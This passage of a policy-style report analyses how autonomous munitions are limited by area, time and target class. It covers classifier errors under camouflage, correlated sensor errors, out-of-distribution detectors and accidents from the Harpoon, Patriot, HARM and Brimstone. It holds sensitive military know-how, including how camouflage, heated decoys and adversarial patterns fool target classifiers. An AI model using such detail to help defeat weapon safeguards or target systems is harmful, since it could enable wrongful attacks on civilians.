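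The ground around a vehicle can also affect the classifier's answer. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes, where they reached 96.8 percent accuracy on images held back for checking. In three new, cluttered scenes, accuracy fell to 22.8 percent. Networks given only the background, with the vehicle blanked out, named 75.6 percent of the vehicles correctly in the familiar scenes but only 6.9 percent in the new ones. Showing only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 percent. The class limit therefore depends on the area limit. If the planner moves the engagement area from ploughed fields to an orchard, the classifier may apply the same list of target classes quite differently.

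### Choosing a target with few lookalikes

A planner can make the class limit safer by choosing a target class that resembles few civilian objects. A radar on a truck chassis shares its wheels, cab and frame with ordinary trucks. A tank has tracks, a turret and a long gun, and the nearest civilian match may be a tracked excavator with its arm extended. The planner also needs a survey of the area, since searching for tanks beside a quarry could be riskier than searching for radars in empty fields. This approach works only if the army wants to destroy something distinctive, and a weapon limited to tanks does not help if the threat to the army's aircraft is a radar.

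A vehicle with few civilian lookalikes may still resemble many military vehicles. In the camouflage experiment by Stein and colleagues, six of the seven vehicle types in the camouflaged test set, including the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, had a similar arrangement of barrel, turret, hull and tracks. An army that permits attacks on only one of these two tanks relies on small differences that camouflage hides.

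The drop in the detector's score depended on the type of camouflage. The score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 54.1 under branches and other foliage, 60.4 under netting and 75.4 under multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves most of the outline intact. Training on pictures with plain black bars across them raised the overall camouflaged score from 56.8 to 62.6, almost half the gain from training on realistic artificial camouflage. Part of the problem was therefore that the detector had rarely seen a partly hidden vehicle.

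Artificial pictures were less useful when the image generator had not been tuned on the material. For multi-spectral camouflage, pictures from the best general generator lowered the detector's average score from 75.4 to 70.9, although results varied by several points between runs. After the team tuned the generator on 14 pairs of pictures made from real examples, the score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 with a larger share of artificial pictures. Engineers can therefore prepare a classifier for a covering they have seen, but the enemy chooses the covering and may use one they have not seen. The scores combine naming and locating targets, so they do not show how often the detector mistook a forbidden type for a permitted one.

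### Gates that measure something else

Designers can make the class limit partly independent by adding a gate, a further test that an object must pass before the munition attacks. The simplest gates measure a physical property:

| Gate | What it needs | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar signal | A receiver that can find the signal's direction | Ordinary trucks and silent decoys | Decoys that transmit, and objects close to the real radar |
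| Size | The distance to the object, for instance from a laser | Cars and large buildings | Trucks of about the same length |
| Speed | Several seconds of steady tracking | Moving trucks | Parked trucks |
| Heat | An infrared camera | Unheated decoys and vehicles that have stood cold | Trucks with a warm engine |
| Being at sea | A chart and a reliable position | Everything on land | Merchant ships and fishing boats |

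A radar signal is the strongest evidence in the table because ordinary trucks do not produce one. But it gives only a direction, which the munition still has to match to a vehicle. At a distance of 2 km, an error of two degrees is about 70 m on the ground, so the munition could attribute the signal to a truck parked 50 m from the radar. The gate also prevents attacks on any radar whose crew has switched it off.

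A size gate adds less protection than the share of vehicles it stops would suggest, because the classifier mistakes many objects for targets partly because they are about the right size. The gate might stop 95 percent of civilian vehicles and still pass nearly every truck that the classifier takes for a radar. The classifier would seldom have mistaken the cars it stops for targets. Heat has a similar weakness, since a delivery truck on its rounds is as warm as a military one.

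Speed is more promising because it depends on what the driver does and little on how the truck looks. In the small area from the earlier calculation, a 10-minute window exposed 0.38 civilian vehicles on average. If only one in ten of them stops there long enough to count as stationary, a rule against attacking moving vehicles reduces the exposure to 0.038, and the chance of wrongly attacking a vehicle is at most 3.7 percent, however bad the classifier is. Observers can check the one-in-ten figure by watching the road, which is much easier than certifying a neural network.

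The figure could still change on the day the weapon is used. During the harvest, trucks wait beside the fields, and a driver who hears a drone may stop and run. A speed gate also does not protect barns or parked machinery, and it prevents the weapon from attacking the enemy's radar while the radar is moving.

Open water is the simplest gate to verify. A munition that arms only there, with a margin for position error, cannot hit a truck, but its class limit still has to separate warships from other ships. Heat or the mere presence of a radar signal would not be enough to do this, because merchant ships also have hot engines and navigation radars. This gate does not help with targets on farmland.

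### When two gates make the same mistake

Suppose the munition attacks only if two classifiers agree, one using an ordinary camera and the other an infrared camera. The camera classifier mistakes 2 percent of trucks for radars and the infrared classifier 5 percent. If their errors are independent, the share of trucks that fool both is:

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

If the infrared classifier misidentifies every truck that the camera classifier misidentifies, both are wrong about 2 percent of trucks, and the infrared classifier prevents no wrong attacks. With 2.5 expected false targets and no radar in the area, the chance of a wrong attack is then 4.9 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if the two classifiers' errors are independent.

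Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive how a correlation raises the joint failure rate of two networks. For error rates a and b and correlation r, the definition of correlation gives:

joint error rate = a × b + r × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

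With rates of 2 and 5 percent, this is 0.1 percent plus r times 3.05 percent:

| Correlation | Of the trucks that fool the camera classifier, share that also fool the infrared one | Share of all trucks that fool both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.41% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 1.02% |
| 0.57 | 92% | 1.84% |
| 0.62, the highest possible with these rates | 100% | 2.00% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 quadruples the joint error rate. Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher values in pairs of small networks trained to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74 when both networks learned from the same pictures, and between 0.57 and 0.66 when they learned from separate ones. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. The networks and pictures were simple, so these values do not transfer to military vehicles,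 but they show that training two classifiers separately does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

The middle column of the table shows the problem another way. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues define a network's error rate as an average over the inputs it will receive, weighted by how often each occurs (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023). A tester who finds an infrared error rate of 5 percent has averaged over trucks in general. On the munition, the infrared classifier matters only for trucks that the camera classifier has already misclassified, and these are not typical of trucks in general.

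A refrigerated milk truck might be among them. It has a box body behind the cab, as some radar vehicles do, and the warm motor of its cooling unit could pass for the radar's generator. The two cameras measure different things, but both measurements wrongly suggest a radar vehicle. Shared training can also lead to shared errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found correlated errors between models trained on the same data and between models that relied on overlapping features. Greater accuracy does not necessarily reduce this correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, although language models are a different technology.

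Faults outside the classifiers can also affect both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that frozen frames, delays and poor alignment between sensors can undermine a combined system while every sensor appears to be working. On the munition, a misaligned infrared camera might examine the real radar while the ordinary camera examines the truck next to it. If the ordinary camera's classifier mistook the truck for a radar, both classifiers would report "radar", although only the infrared one would be correct.

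The enemy can also make errors coincide on purpose. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns to defeat image detectors and suggests using them in future physical decoys. A decoy maker who knows about the infrared camera can add a heater to fool it too.

The best argument for a second sensor is that it fails for different reasons than the first. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that some pairs of sensors have entirely uncorrelated errors, since bad weather disturbs a camera but not a radar, and stray metal objects disturb a radar but not a camera. This is plausible for weather but less convincing for the objects being detected. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a counterexample in which radar and laser sensors both tend to miss the same stationary object, because the software for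 each has trouble separating it from the background.

Designers can remove some common causes. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes a freight-train system with two channels that have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. Fog, sand and snow can still affect both cameras, but the designers expect at least one channel to detect and report the fault. A munition could use the same arrangement and abort in fog. But a milk truck in clear weather would not trigger a fault report, because both cameras would be working normally.

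To find out how independent two gates are, a tester has to show both the same trucks. If the tester may assume independence, 149 trucks without an error support the 2 percent rate at 95 percent confidence, and 59 support the 5 percent rate. Showing the joint rate of 0.1 percent directly takes almost 3,000 trucks without an error. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving the correlation to be low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so the smaller samples are not enough if independence has to be shown.

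*FDCT* (2025) describes a public collection of several hundred thousand frames that show ten vehicle types in both visible light and infrared. Only two of the types, a pickup and a sport vehicle, are plainly civilian. A tester could use the collection to see whether errors on military vehicles coincide, but would have to film delivery trucks separately.

Adding more classifiers and letting them vote has a limit too, because no voting rule can correct an error that all of them share (Nagao and Machida, 2026, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*). Requiring unanimity, the strictest rule, also rejects more real targets. If the camera classifier recognises 72 percent of radars and the infrared one 90 percent, and their misses are independent, the munition attacks only 65 percent of the radars it meets.

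### Detectors for unfamiliar objects

A gate could check whether the classifier has learned about anything like the object, instead of confirming that the object is a radar. The envelope limits do not test for this. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish the conditions for which designers approve a system from those its model has learned. A car approved for European roads may meet a European traffic sign that was too rare in its training pictures for the model to learn. Likewise, a crop sprayer with folded arms can be inside the engagement area, within the time window and in perfect light, and still be new to the classifier.

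Most detectors for such objects rely on the classifier itself. Some check how confident it is, and others check whether its internal description of the object resembles those of the training pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither check is reliable, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and a detector based on its internal descriptions scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

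Larger models also failed often. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on a standard set of everyday photographs, and set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95 percent of familiar pictures. At that setting, the detectors based on confidence accepted an average of more than 60 percent of unfamiliar pictures.

Training an extra class called "something else" helps only if the unfamiliar objects resemble the examples in it. In another test, Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "something else". It correctly placed bottles and cans there, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. By analogy, a classifier with cars and vans in its extra class might place a bus there but not the crop sprayer, whose folded arms look like an antenna.

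Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from the US Navy and Air Force, tested such a detector on radar images of military vehicles in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained networks on simulated images of ten vehicle types, with heavy artificial noise. The detector measured how far each new image lay from the training images in the network's internal representation, with a threshold set to flag about 1 percent of familiar images. They then tested four of the networks on 1,345 real images of the same ten types.

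The detector flagged every picture of random noise and every photograph of small household objects, but it was much less useful on the real vehicle images. It passed 68 to 84 percent of them as familiar, and the networks misclassified 8 to 24 percent of those. Of the vehicle images it flagged, the networks had classified 52 to 78 percent correctly.

Using the detector with the most accurate network would be a poor trade-off for a weapon. Without the detector, the network named 87 percent of the images correctly and 13 percent wrongly. If it had refused to answer whenever the detector flagged an image, it would have named 62 percent correctly and just under 6 percent wrongly. That would have removed more than half of the errors, but also 29 percent of the correct answers. A commander might accept that loss near a village. But the test contained no unknown vehicle types, so it does not show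 how many crop sprayers the detector would catch.

This kind of gate also brings back the circularity. If the classifier's internal description of a truck closely matches that of a radar, the classifier labels the truck a radar, and the detector, which uses the same description, does not flag it as unusual. The two errors have the same cause, so it would be wrong to multiply their rates as if they were independent.

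### When the label is right and the attack is wrong

Every gate described so far is meant to establish what an object is. Whether a force may attack the object also depends on who is using it, for what, and who is nearby, and even a flawless classifier would not establish these facts.

A captured vehicle is the clearest case. If the munition's own side is using a captured enemy radar, the label "radar vehicle" is correct but the attack is still a mistake. At the rates in the example from Kish and colleagues (72 percent for a real radar and 2.5 percent for a false target), one captured radar in the engagement area adds as much to the expected number of wrong attacks as about 29 trucks. A better classifier increases this risk because it recognises the captured radar more often. The planner can avoid this by asking friendly units where their captured equipment is and keeping the engagement area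 away from it.

Military ambulances are a problem mainly for lists that permit troop carriers. Armies have built ambulances on the same hulls as their carriers, including the American M113. The M113 is one of seven vehicle classes in an infrared collection that *FDCT* also uses, and the label "M113" fits both the carrier and the ambulance. A red cross on the side may help a person with a clear view, but mud or netting can cover it, and paint may hardly show in infrared. If engineers train the classifier to look for the cross, protecting the wounded depends on the classifier again. An advantage of a short list that permits only radars is that it avoids most encounters with ambulances.

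Crews can surrender or leave at any moment. Soldiers who climb out with their hands raised are no longer lawful targets, but their vehicle looks the same as it did a minute earlier. An abandoned radar still belongs to the target class, and attacking it may waste the munition or kill somebody who has come to inspect it. A radar-signal gate helps because a transmitting radar is unlikely to be abandoned and a crew that wants to surrender will probably switch it off. It does not protect a crew that surrenders while the transmitter is running.

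Civilians can also be next to a genuine target. A farm worker's car may stop beside the radar, and an attack that was acceptable at 06:10 may be unacceptable by 06:12. Designers could add a detector for people that can only block attacks, so that its false alarms would waste munitions rather than kill people. It would still miss people inside a vehicle or under trees, and the public detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested did poorly on military footage. Restricting the list to objects that are military by nature, as some propose, would not help here, because the radar is undisputedly military. A lighter warhead and a shorter window would reduce the danger to the farm worker, but the munition would still attack without detecting the car.

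## What happened when earlier weapons relied on such limits?

Armed forces have used weapons that find their own targets since the Second World War. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, dates the first mass-produced American example to May 1943, when an air-dropped torpedo began homing on the sound of German submarines. One speaker at an expert meeting, summarised in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), argued that such weapons have stayed predictable because forces restrict their tasks and where they are used. That argument can be tested against accidents involving these weapons and the changes militaries made to them.

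### The Harpoon that hit a merchant ship

The Harpoon is an American anti-ship missile that finds its target with its own radar, according to The National Interest's *Warships Destroyed*. On 12 December 1988, the US Navy fired one during an exercise near Hawaii. The intended target was a hulk, an old ship set out to be hit.

The Navy relied mainly on keeping other ships away. It had closed a practice range of several thousand square miles, given notice four days ahead and broadcast warnings by radio. In the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), a Navy spokesman said crews normally search the area for ships and aircraft before firing, but an inquiry still had to establish whether they had done so that day. The missile that hit the freighter carried no explosive.

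A jet launched the missile from beyond visual range of both the hulk and an Indian freighter, the Jag Vivek. The missile struck the freighter and killed a crewman. In a statement quoted in Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988), the Navy said it had fired the missile close enough to the freighter's path for the seeker to guide on the wrong ship. The Navy also said the freighter was in restricted waters. Its captain replied that the range had given him a course to steer and told him he was clear of the area 40 minutes before the impact. Both accounts date from the first two days after the impact, before the inquiry reported.

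A shorter time window would hardly have helped. At the range and speed the Navy gave, a Harpoon flies for less than six minutes. A freighter making 15 knots covers about 2.6 km in that time, so the Jag Vivek must already have been close to the point of impact when the pilot fired. A thorough search just before launch should have found it. A tighter area limit in the missile might also have worked, because the Navy knew where its hulk was and could have made the seeker ignore ships further from it. How much this would have helped depends on the distance between the two ships, which neither newspaper gives. A better classifier is less certain to have helped, since a hulk and a freighter are both large steel ships and may look similar on radar.

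The Navy had in effect assumed that N, the expected number of false targets, was close to zero, but the presence of one ship made that assumption wrong. Leaving out the explosive reduced the harm, but a missile weighing about 450 kg and travelling at 1,100 km/h can still kill people.

### The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles from the ground. Its classifier uses radar tracks instead of pictures. It compares an object's flight profile with stored criteria and checks whether the object answers an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. CNAS (2017) describes two operating modes, semi-automatic and automatic.

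In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limits on Patriot units were mostly rules about target classes. The units were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence task, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on signals from radars such as Patriot's own.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, and the aircraft did not respond to the IFF query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen.

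The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributing causes found by the RAF's board of inquiry. The criteria in the computer were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode. It also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

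*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A British minister told Parliament that the rules themselves had not been robust enough to protect friendly aircraft (Hansard, 2004).

A narrower target class might have saved the Tornado without any new sensor. Deleting the flight profiles of missiles that Iraq did not have would have left fewer profiles for a descending aircraft to match. Waiting to fire would probably have worked too, since the board expected the software to reclassify the aircraft once its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system, so human control of the launch added less protection than it might seem.

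A Patriot battery shot down a second allied aircraft in the same war, after classifying it as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted three dead in the two incidents. It also gave the figures that explain how a low error rate can still produce a bad record. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The error rate looks very different depending on the denominator:

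wrong attacks per friendly sortie: 2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005 percent

wrong attacks per engagement: 2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18 percent

The second figure matches the 18 percent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The first is only a rough guide, because some sorties never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, which would make the error rate even lower. Nearly one engagement in five was still against an ally, because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles.

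The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control. A corridor is an area limit that forbids attacks in one strip of sky. It would have to be wide enough for a damaged aircraft or a lost pilot.

C-RAM, which defends military bases by firing at incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has a better reported record with such limits than Patriot. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where the gun may fire. A commander switches it on for limited periods, and its rounds destroy themselves if they miss. A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that nobody had reported any collateral damage in 11 years. This was a spoken answer, not an inquiry's finding, and C-RAM has a much shorter reach than Patriot. Still, C-RAM's area limit is updated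 as the aircraft it has to protect move, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked even a direct link to their headquarters.

Aircraft are still sometimes mistaken for missiles. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Middle East, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified an American F/A-18 as an anti-ship missile and shot it down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

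### The anti-radiation missile that landed in Sofia

The American HARM missile, used in NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, homes on radar signals. Its class limit was physical because the seeker had nothing to follow without a signal. Neither NATO's account nor the press reports mention a geographical limit on the missile.

On 28 April, a Yugoslav radar near the Bulgarian border locked on to a NATO jet, and the pilot fired a HARM in self-defence. Somebody then switched the radar off. The missile flew on into Bulgaria and wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia, but nobody was hurt. NATO's spokesman confirmed this sequence in CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* speculated that Yugoslav forces had deliberately provoked the shot, then cut the signal, leaving the missile to fly to the end of its range.

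Other missiles also strayed. By 7 June, six had fallen on Bulgarian territory since the conflict began, and NATO had admitted that five came from its aircraft, according to a British government answer in Hansard (1999). None caused injuries.

A better classifier would have made no difference, because after the radar stopped transmitting there was nothing left to classify. The missile lacked abort logic, a rule for what to do when its target disappeared. A time limit would have been an imprecise substitute, because a supersonic missile covers 30 miles in less than three minutes and every ten seconds of extra flight adds at least 3 km. A geofence along the border could have stopped the missile if it could have determined its position accurately and destroyed itself over empty ground.

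### Permitted and forbidden zones for anti-radiation missiles

Later versions of the missile can determine their own position. One upgrade replaced the mechanical gyroscopes with fibre-optic ones and added a satellite receiver, so that crews could define zones where the missile may come down and zones where it may not. AFCEA's *Smart Missile Ready for Action*, which relies largely on the manufacturer, Raytheon, reports that the missile stores up to four regions, each with up to 25 forbidden zones. If the radar stops transmitting, the missile can attack an alternative target that the crew loaded earlier.

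A permitted zone protects everybody outside it, including people the planner never thought about, while a forbidden zone protects only what somebody put on the list. A clinic that opened last month is therefore exposed unless the planners have learned about it. A large city could also have more schools and hospitals than 25 zones can cover individually.

In a 2014 test, an F-16 fired an upgraded missile at a radar transmitter while a similar one was operating inside a forbidden zone. The missile hit the intended transmitter, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems (2014). This is the best public demonstration of what an area limit can do, because the two signals were alike and differed only in position. But it was one shot at a prepared target, and a single success shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below 95 percent.

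A separate US Navy upgrade, the AARGM, also has such zones. Its maker, Northrop Grumman, states in the *AARGM Datasheet* that the zones prevent collateral damage, using satellite and inertial navigation together with stored terrain data. This design meets one condition for runtime assurance, because a trusted part can check the zone without the seeker.

Independent evidence on that trusted part is less reassuring. *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes anomalies in the missile's guidance and navigation computer and problems with software stability. In eight live firings, two missiles hit nothing of military value. With so few shots, the true failure rate could be as high as 60 percent at 95 percent confidence. The weapon averaged 33 hours between serious failures, against a requirement of 72.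 The Navy nevertheless fielded the software in July 2017 without completing operational testing. DOT&E did not link any of these faults to a missile leaving its zone, but it also published no test result for the zones themselves, which a planner would want before drawing a permitted zone next to a hospital.

The zones were meant to make the missile usable in more places as well as to make each shot safer. In Iraq in 2003, the rules of engagement "greatly restricted" the older missile's use, and an earlier Pentagon test report on the AARGM listed this among the reasons for replacing it. A commander with the new missile may therefore fire it in places where the old one was forbidden, and the additional shots near civilians could offset some of the safety gained per shot.

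The AARGM also addresses the problem that sent a missile to Sofia. If a radar shuts down, the missile can continue to the site and search for the equipment with its own small radar. That reduces the risk of a long stray flight, but the missile then has to recognise an object on the ground that is not transmitting, much as the munition over the farmland does. The earlier test report warned that no American test range could adequately assess how well the missile would tell targets apart, because this required mock targets that resembled the enemy's equipment both physically and electronically. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and Northrop Grumman Conduct New AARGM-ER Live-Fire Test* (2026) reports that the Navy still lists the zones among the missile's capabilities.

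### Brimstone and the return of a human designator

Brimstone is a British missile designed to destroy armoured vehicles. The original version searched with a short-wavelength radar and classified vehicles in flight. Its limits are the closest of any missile here to those in the mission file for the farmland. A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists the target's position, the points where the search starts and stops, a self-destruct setting and a choice of attack mode. CSIS calls the searched area a "kill box", in which the missile can strike vehicles that the aircraft's crew cannot see. The start point also protects people along the way, because the missile ignores everything until it reaches that point, according to Army Technology.

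FlightGlobal reported that the missile's combination of radar seeker and fire-and-forget use had been a challenge for British planners ever since it entered service. According to Defense Media Network, the rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan required a person to watch the target until the moment of impact. It gives the example of a school bus full of children, which has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. This is a journalist's illustration, not a measurement, but it explains well why the missile was changed. From 2008, British Tornados carried a version with an added laser seeker, a change that no accident had prompted. A person marks the vehicle with a laser, and the missile flies to the reflection.

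Tighter limits would not have solved the problem on a village street, where the bus and the pickup could be 20 metres apart. A better classifier could have told the two vehicles apart, and a camera might have done so easily, but neither would have shown who was in the pickup. The British therefore let a person choose the target and gave up the missile's ability to search on its own wherever civilians were mixed with fighters.

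A human designator makes mistakes too. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and people made most of those misidentifications. The comparison between Brimstone's two versions therefore depends on two error rates, neither of which is public.

The British kept autonomous search. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) still lists fire-and-forget as one of three modes, alongside laser guidance and a combination of laser and radar for fast-moving targets in clutter. Think Defence reports that on 19 October 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced clearances for using Brimstone 3 on the Protector drone. Fire-and-forget, the original mode, still makes sense against an armoured column in open country, where there are few civilian vehicles such as buses.

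### Search areas that grew too large

The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, had an area limit that expanded in flight. The crew fired it along a bearing towards an enemy ship. If the missile's radar found nothing there, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached since launch.

For example, a ship making 30 knots can be anywhere within 28 km after half an hour, an area of about 2,400 km². After an hour, the area is about 9,700 km². If there is one neutral ship per 500 km², the missile could meet about five in the smaller area and 19 in the larger. The Harpoon accident off Hawaii involved only one neutral ship. The Navy never used this version of the Tomahawk in combat and later withdrew it, so nobody learned how it would have performed.

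A more recent position report or a faster missile would have kept the area smaller, and a seeker that could reliably tell warships from merchant ships would have lowered the risk at each encounter.

LOCAAS, a small American munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War, was designed to find and attack mobile missile launchers. It compared its sensor data with a library of approved targets. It could fly out 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles (about 160 km²). The tests went well, but CNAS reports that the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they considered the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially with a larger area or a longer search. A data link would have let a person intervene, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

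The search model supports their caution. In Jacques's example, success began to fall quickly at a rate of 0.01 false target attacks per km². At that rate, a munition that searched the whole box and found no launcher would make a wrong attack about 80 percent of the time. LOCAAS may have had a much lower rate, and it would have needed one to search an area this large without frequent wrong attacks.

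US forces did use a weapon that searches a far smaller area than LOCAAS, the CBU-105, in combat in Iraq in 2003. This bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles chosen by a person, and each munition then selects its own vehicle. One bomb covers about 1,500 by 500 feet, and the LOCAAS box was some 2,300 times as large. The weapons also differed in that a person had already chosen the group of vehicles for the CBU-105, which made the smaller area possible.

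Location was the main safeguard against unintended attacks by the CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. The mine's sonar listened for submarines and ignored surface ships, and the mine released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. CNAS rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low, because there is no civilian traffic at that depth and friendly submarines would know where the mines were. A better classifier would have added little protection. The remaining risk was that a friendly submarine would stray or have an outdated chart.

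### Harpy and its list of radar signals

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks radars. The newer Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours over an area that a person has designated and strikes radars that match set parameters, according to a description quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020).

A nine-hour window would be reckless for a munition that looks for truck-shaped objects, because at two vehicles an hour, 18 would cross the small area in the farmland. None of those vehicles transmits a radar signal, so they are not false targets for the Harpy. Its window can be this long because its class limit depends on a physical property that most civilian objects lack.

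The weak point is that a signal can identify the type of radar but not its owner, and a neutral country or the munition's own side may operate the same type. As with Patriot, a planner should cut the list down to the radars that this enemy has, and keep the area away from anyone else who has them. The munition's long endurance also makes the time limit nearly useless as a backstop if navigation fails. At the 50 m/s assumed for the farmland munition, nine hours of flight covers more than 1,600 km. Jensen's source describes the design but not its combat record, so we can learn little from this case about how often such a weapon picks the wrong radar.

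### Learned seekers in Ukraine

There is much less public evidence about weapons with learned seekers. The clearest candidate is still the Russian V2U. The ones that Ukrainian analysts examined apparently had no command receiver. If the whole type lacks one, nobody can call off an attack after launch, and any limit has to be on board. One cannot tell from the missing receiver whether Russian planners load a boundary, a deadline or a list of target classes.

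The results are just as hard to interpret. The civilian casualties that CSIS mentions could have come from a classifier that mistook a car for a military vehicle, from faulty navigation, or from an operator who did not care what was in the area. Only the first cause would be evidence about the classifier, and only the second about the geofence. The analysts also work for a country at war with Russia, although other experts could check a wreck to see whether the radio is missing.

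When an operator picks the target and software takes over only for the dive, the software only has to track one object. This resembles the laser-guided Brimstone. The only possible false targets are objects close enough for the software to confuse with the chosen vehicle, and a jammed link in the last seconds matters less. A good record in assisted dives is weak support for removing the operator, because it doesn't show how the same software would perform if it searched alone.

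The questions raised by the anti-radiation missiles also apply to a maker's claim that a munition with a learned classifier attacks only tanks inside a set zone. To test that claim, someone outside the company would have to fire the munition near the edge of the zone, with a tank lookalike on the other side, enough times to measure a failure rate. The AARGM's failure rate was still very uncertain after eight shots, and that missile had an official tester willing to publish its misses.

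### Cases and causes

| Case | Main limit | What went wrong or caused concern | Most promising change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpoon, 1988 | Closed sea area | A merchant ship was within the seeker's reach | A search just before launch, or a smaller search area |
| HARM, 1999 | Only radar signals | The signal stopped and the missile flew on | Abort logic with a geofence |
| Patriot, 2003 | Target classes and self-defence rules | Broad criteria and failed IFF | Narrower criteria, safe corridors and better communications |
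| HARM upgrades and AARGM | Permitted and forbidden zones | Little public testing of the zones; navigation faults in the AARGM | Independent tests at the zone's edge |
| Original Brimstone | Programmed search area | Civilian and hostile vehicles looked alike to the radar | A person who designates the target |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Search area based on the target's speed | The area grew during the flight | Newer position reports and better ship recognition |
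| LOCAAS | Search box and target library | Leaders judged the risk too high | A smaller area or a data link |
| CAPTOR | Deep water and submarine sounds | Friendly submarines could stray | Accurate charts |
| Harpy | Designated area and radar parameters | A signal does not show who owns the radar | A shorter list and a better-chosen area |
| V2U | Unknown | Civilian casualties of unclear cause | Unclear without knowing the cause |

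Published cases are a biased sample. The Tornado's loss led to inquiries in two countries because an ally had shot it down, and the missile in Sofia landed in a friendly capital with reporters nearby. When a munition hits a truck behind enemy lines, the army that launched it may never find out, and the people who find the wreck cannot read its mission file. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and so is DOT&E's explanation of the two failed AARGM shots. Successful limits are also underreported, because nobody has a reason to investigate when a missile turns away from a hospital. The number of launches is missing for most of these weapons, so the table can suggest how limits fail but not their failure rate.

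## What do military policy and the law of war require of these limits?

For earlier weapons, designers and commanders mostly chose the limits. Written US policy now requires limits on time and area, and diplomats have spent three years drafting an international version. The law of war, which is older than both, barely mentions such limits. It imposes duties on the people who plan an attack, and a limit matters legally only to the extent that it helps them meet those duties.

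### The US directive before and after 2023

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe that matches what the commander and operator intend | A timeframe and a geographic area, plus other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
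| If the weapon cannot keep to them | It ends the engagement or seeks further input from the operator | The same |
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | They "will ensure" that the weapon behaves this way | They must provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Risk to bystanders | No separate item in the senior review | Before development, reviewers verify that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets |

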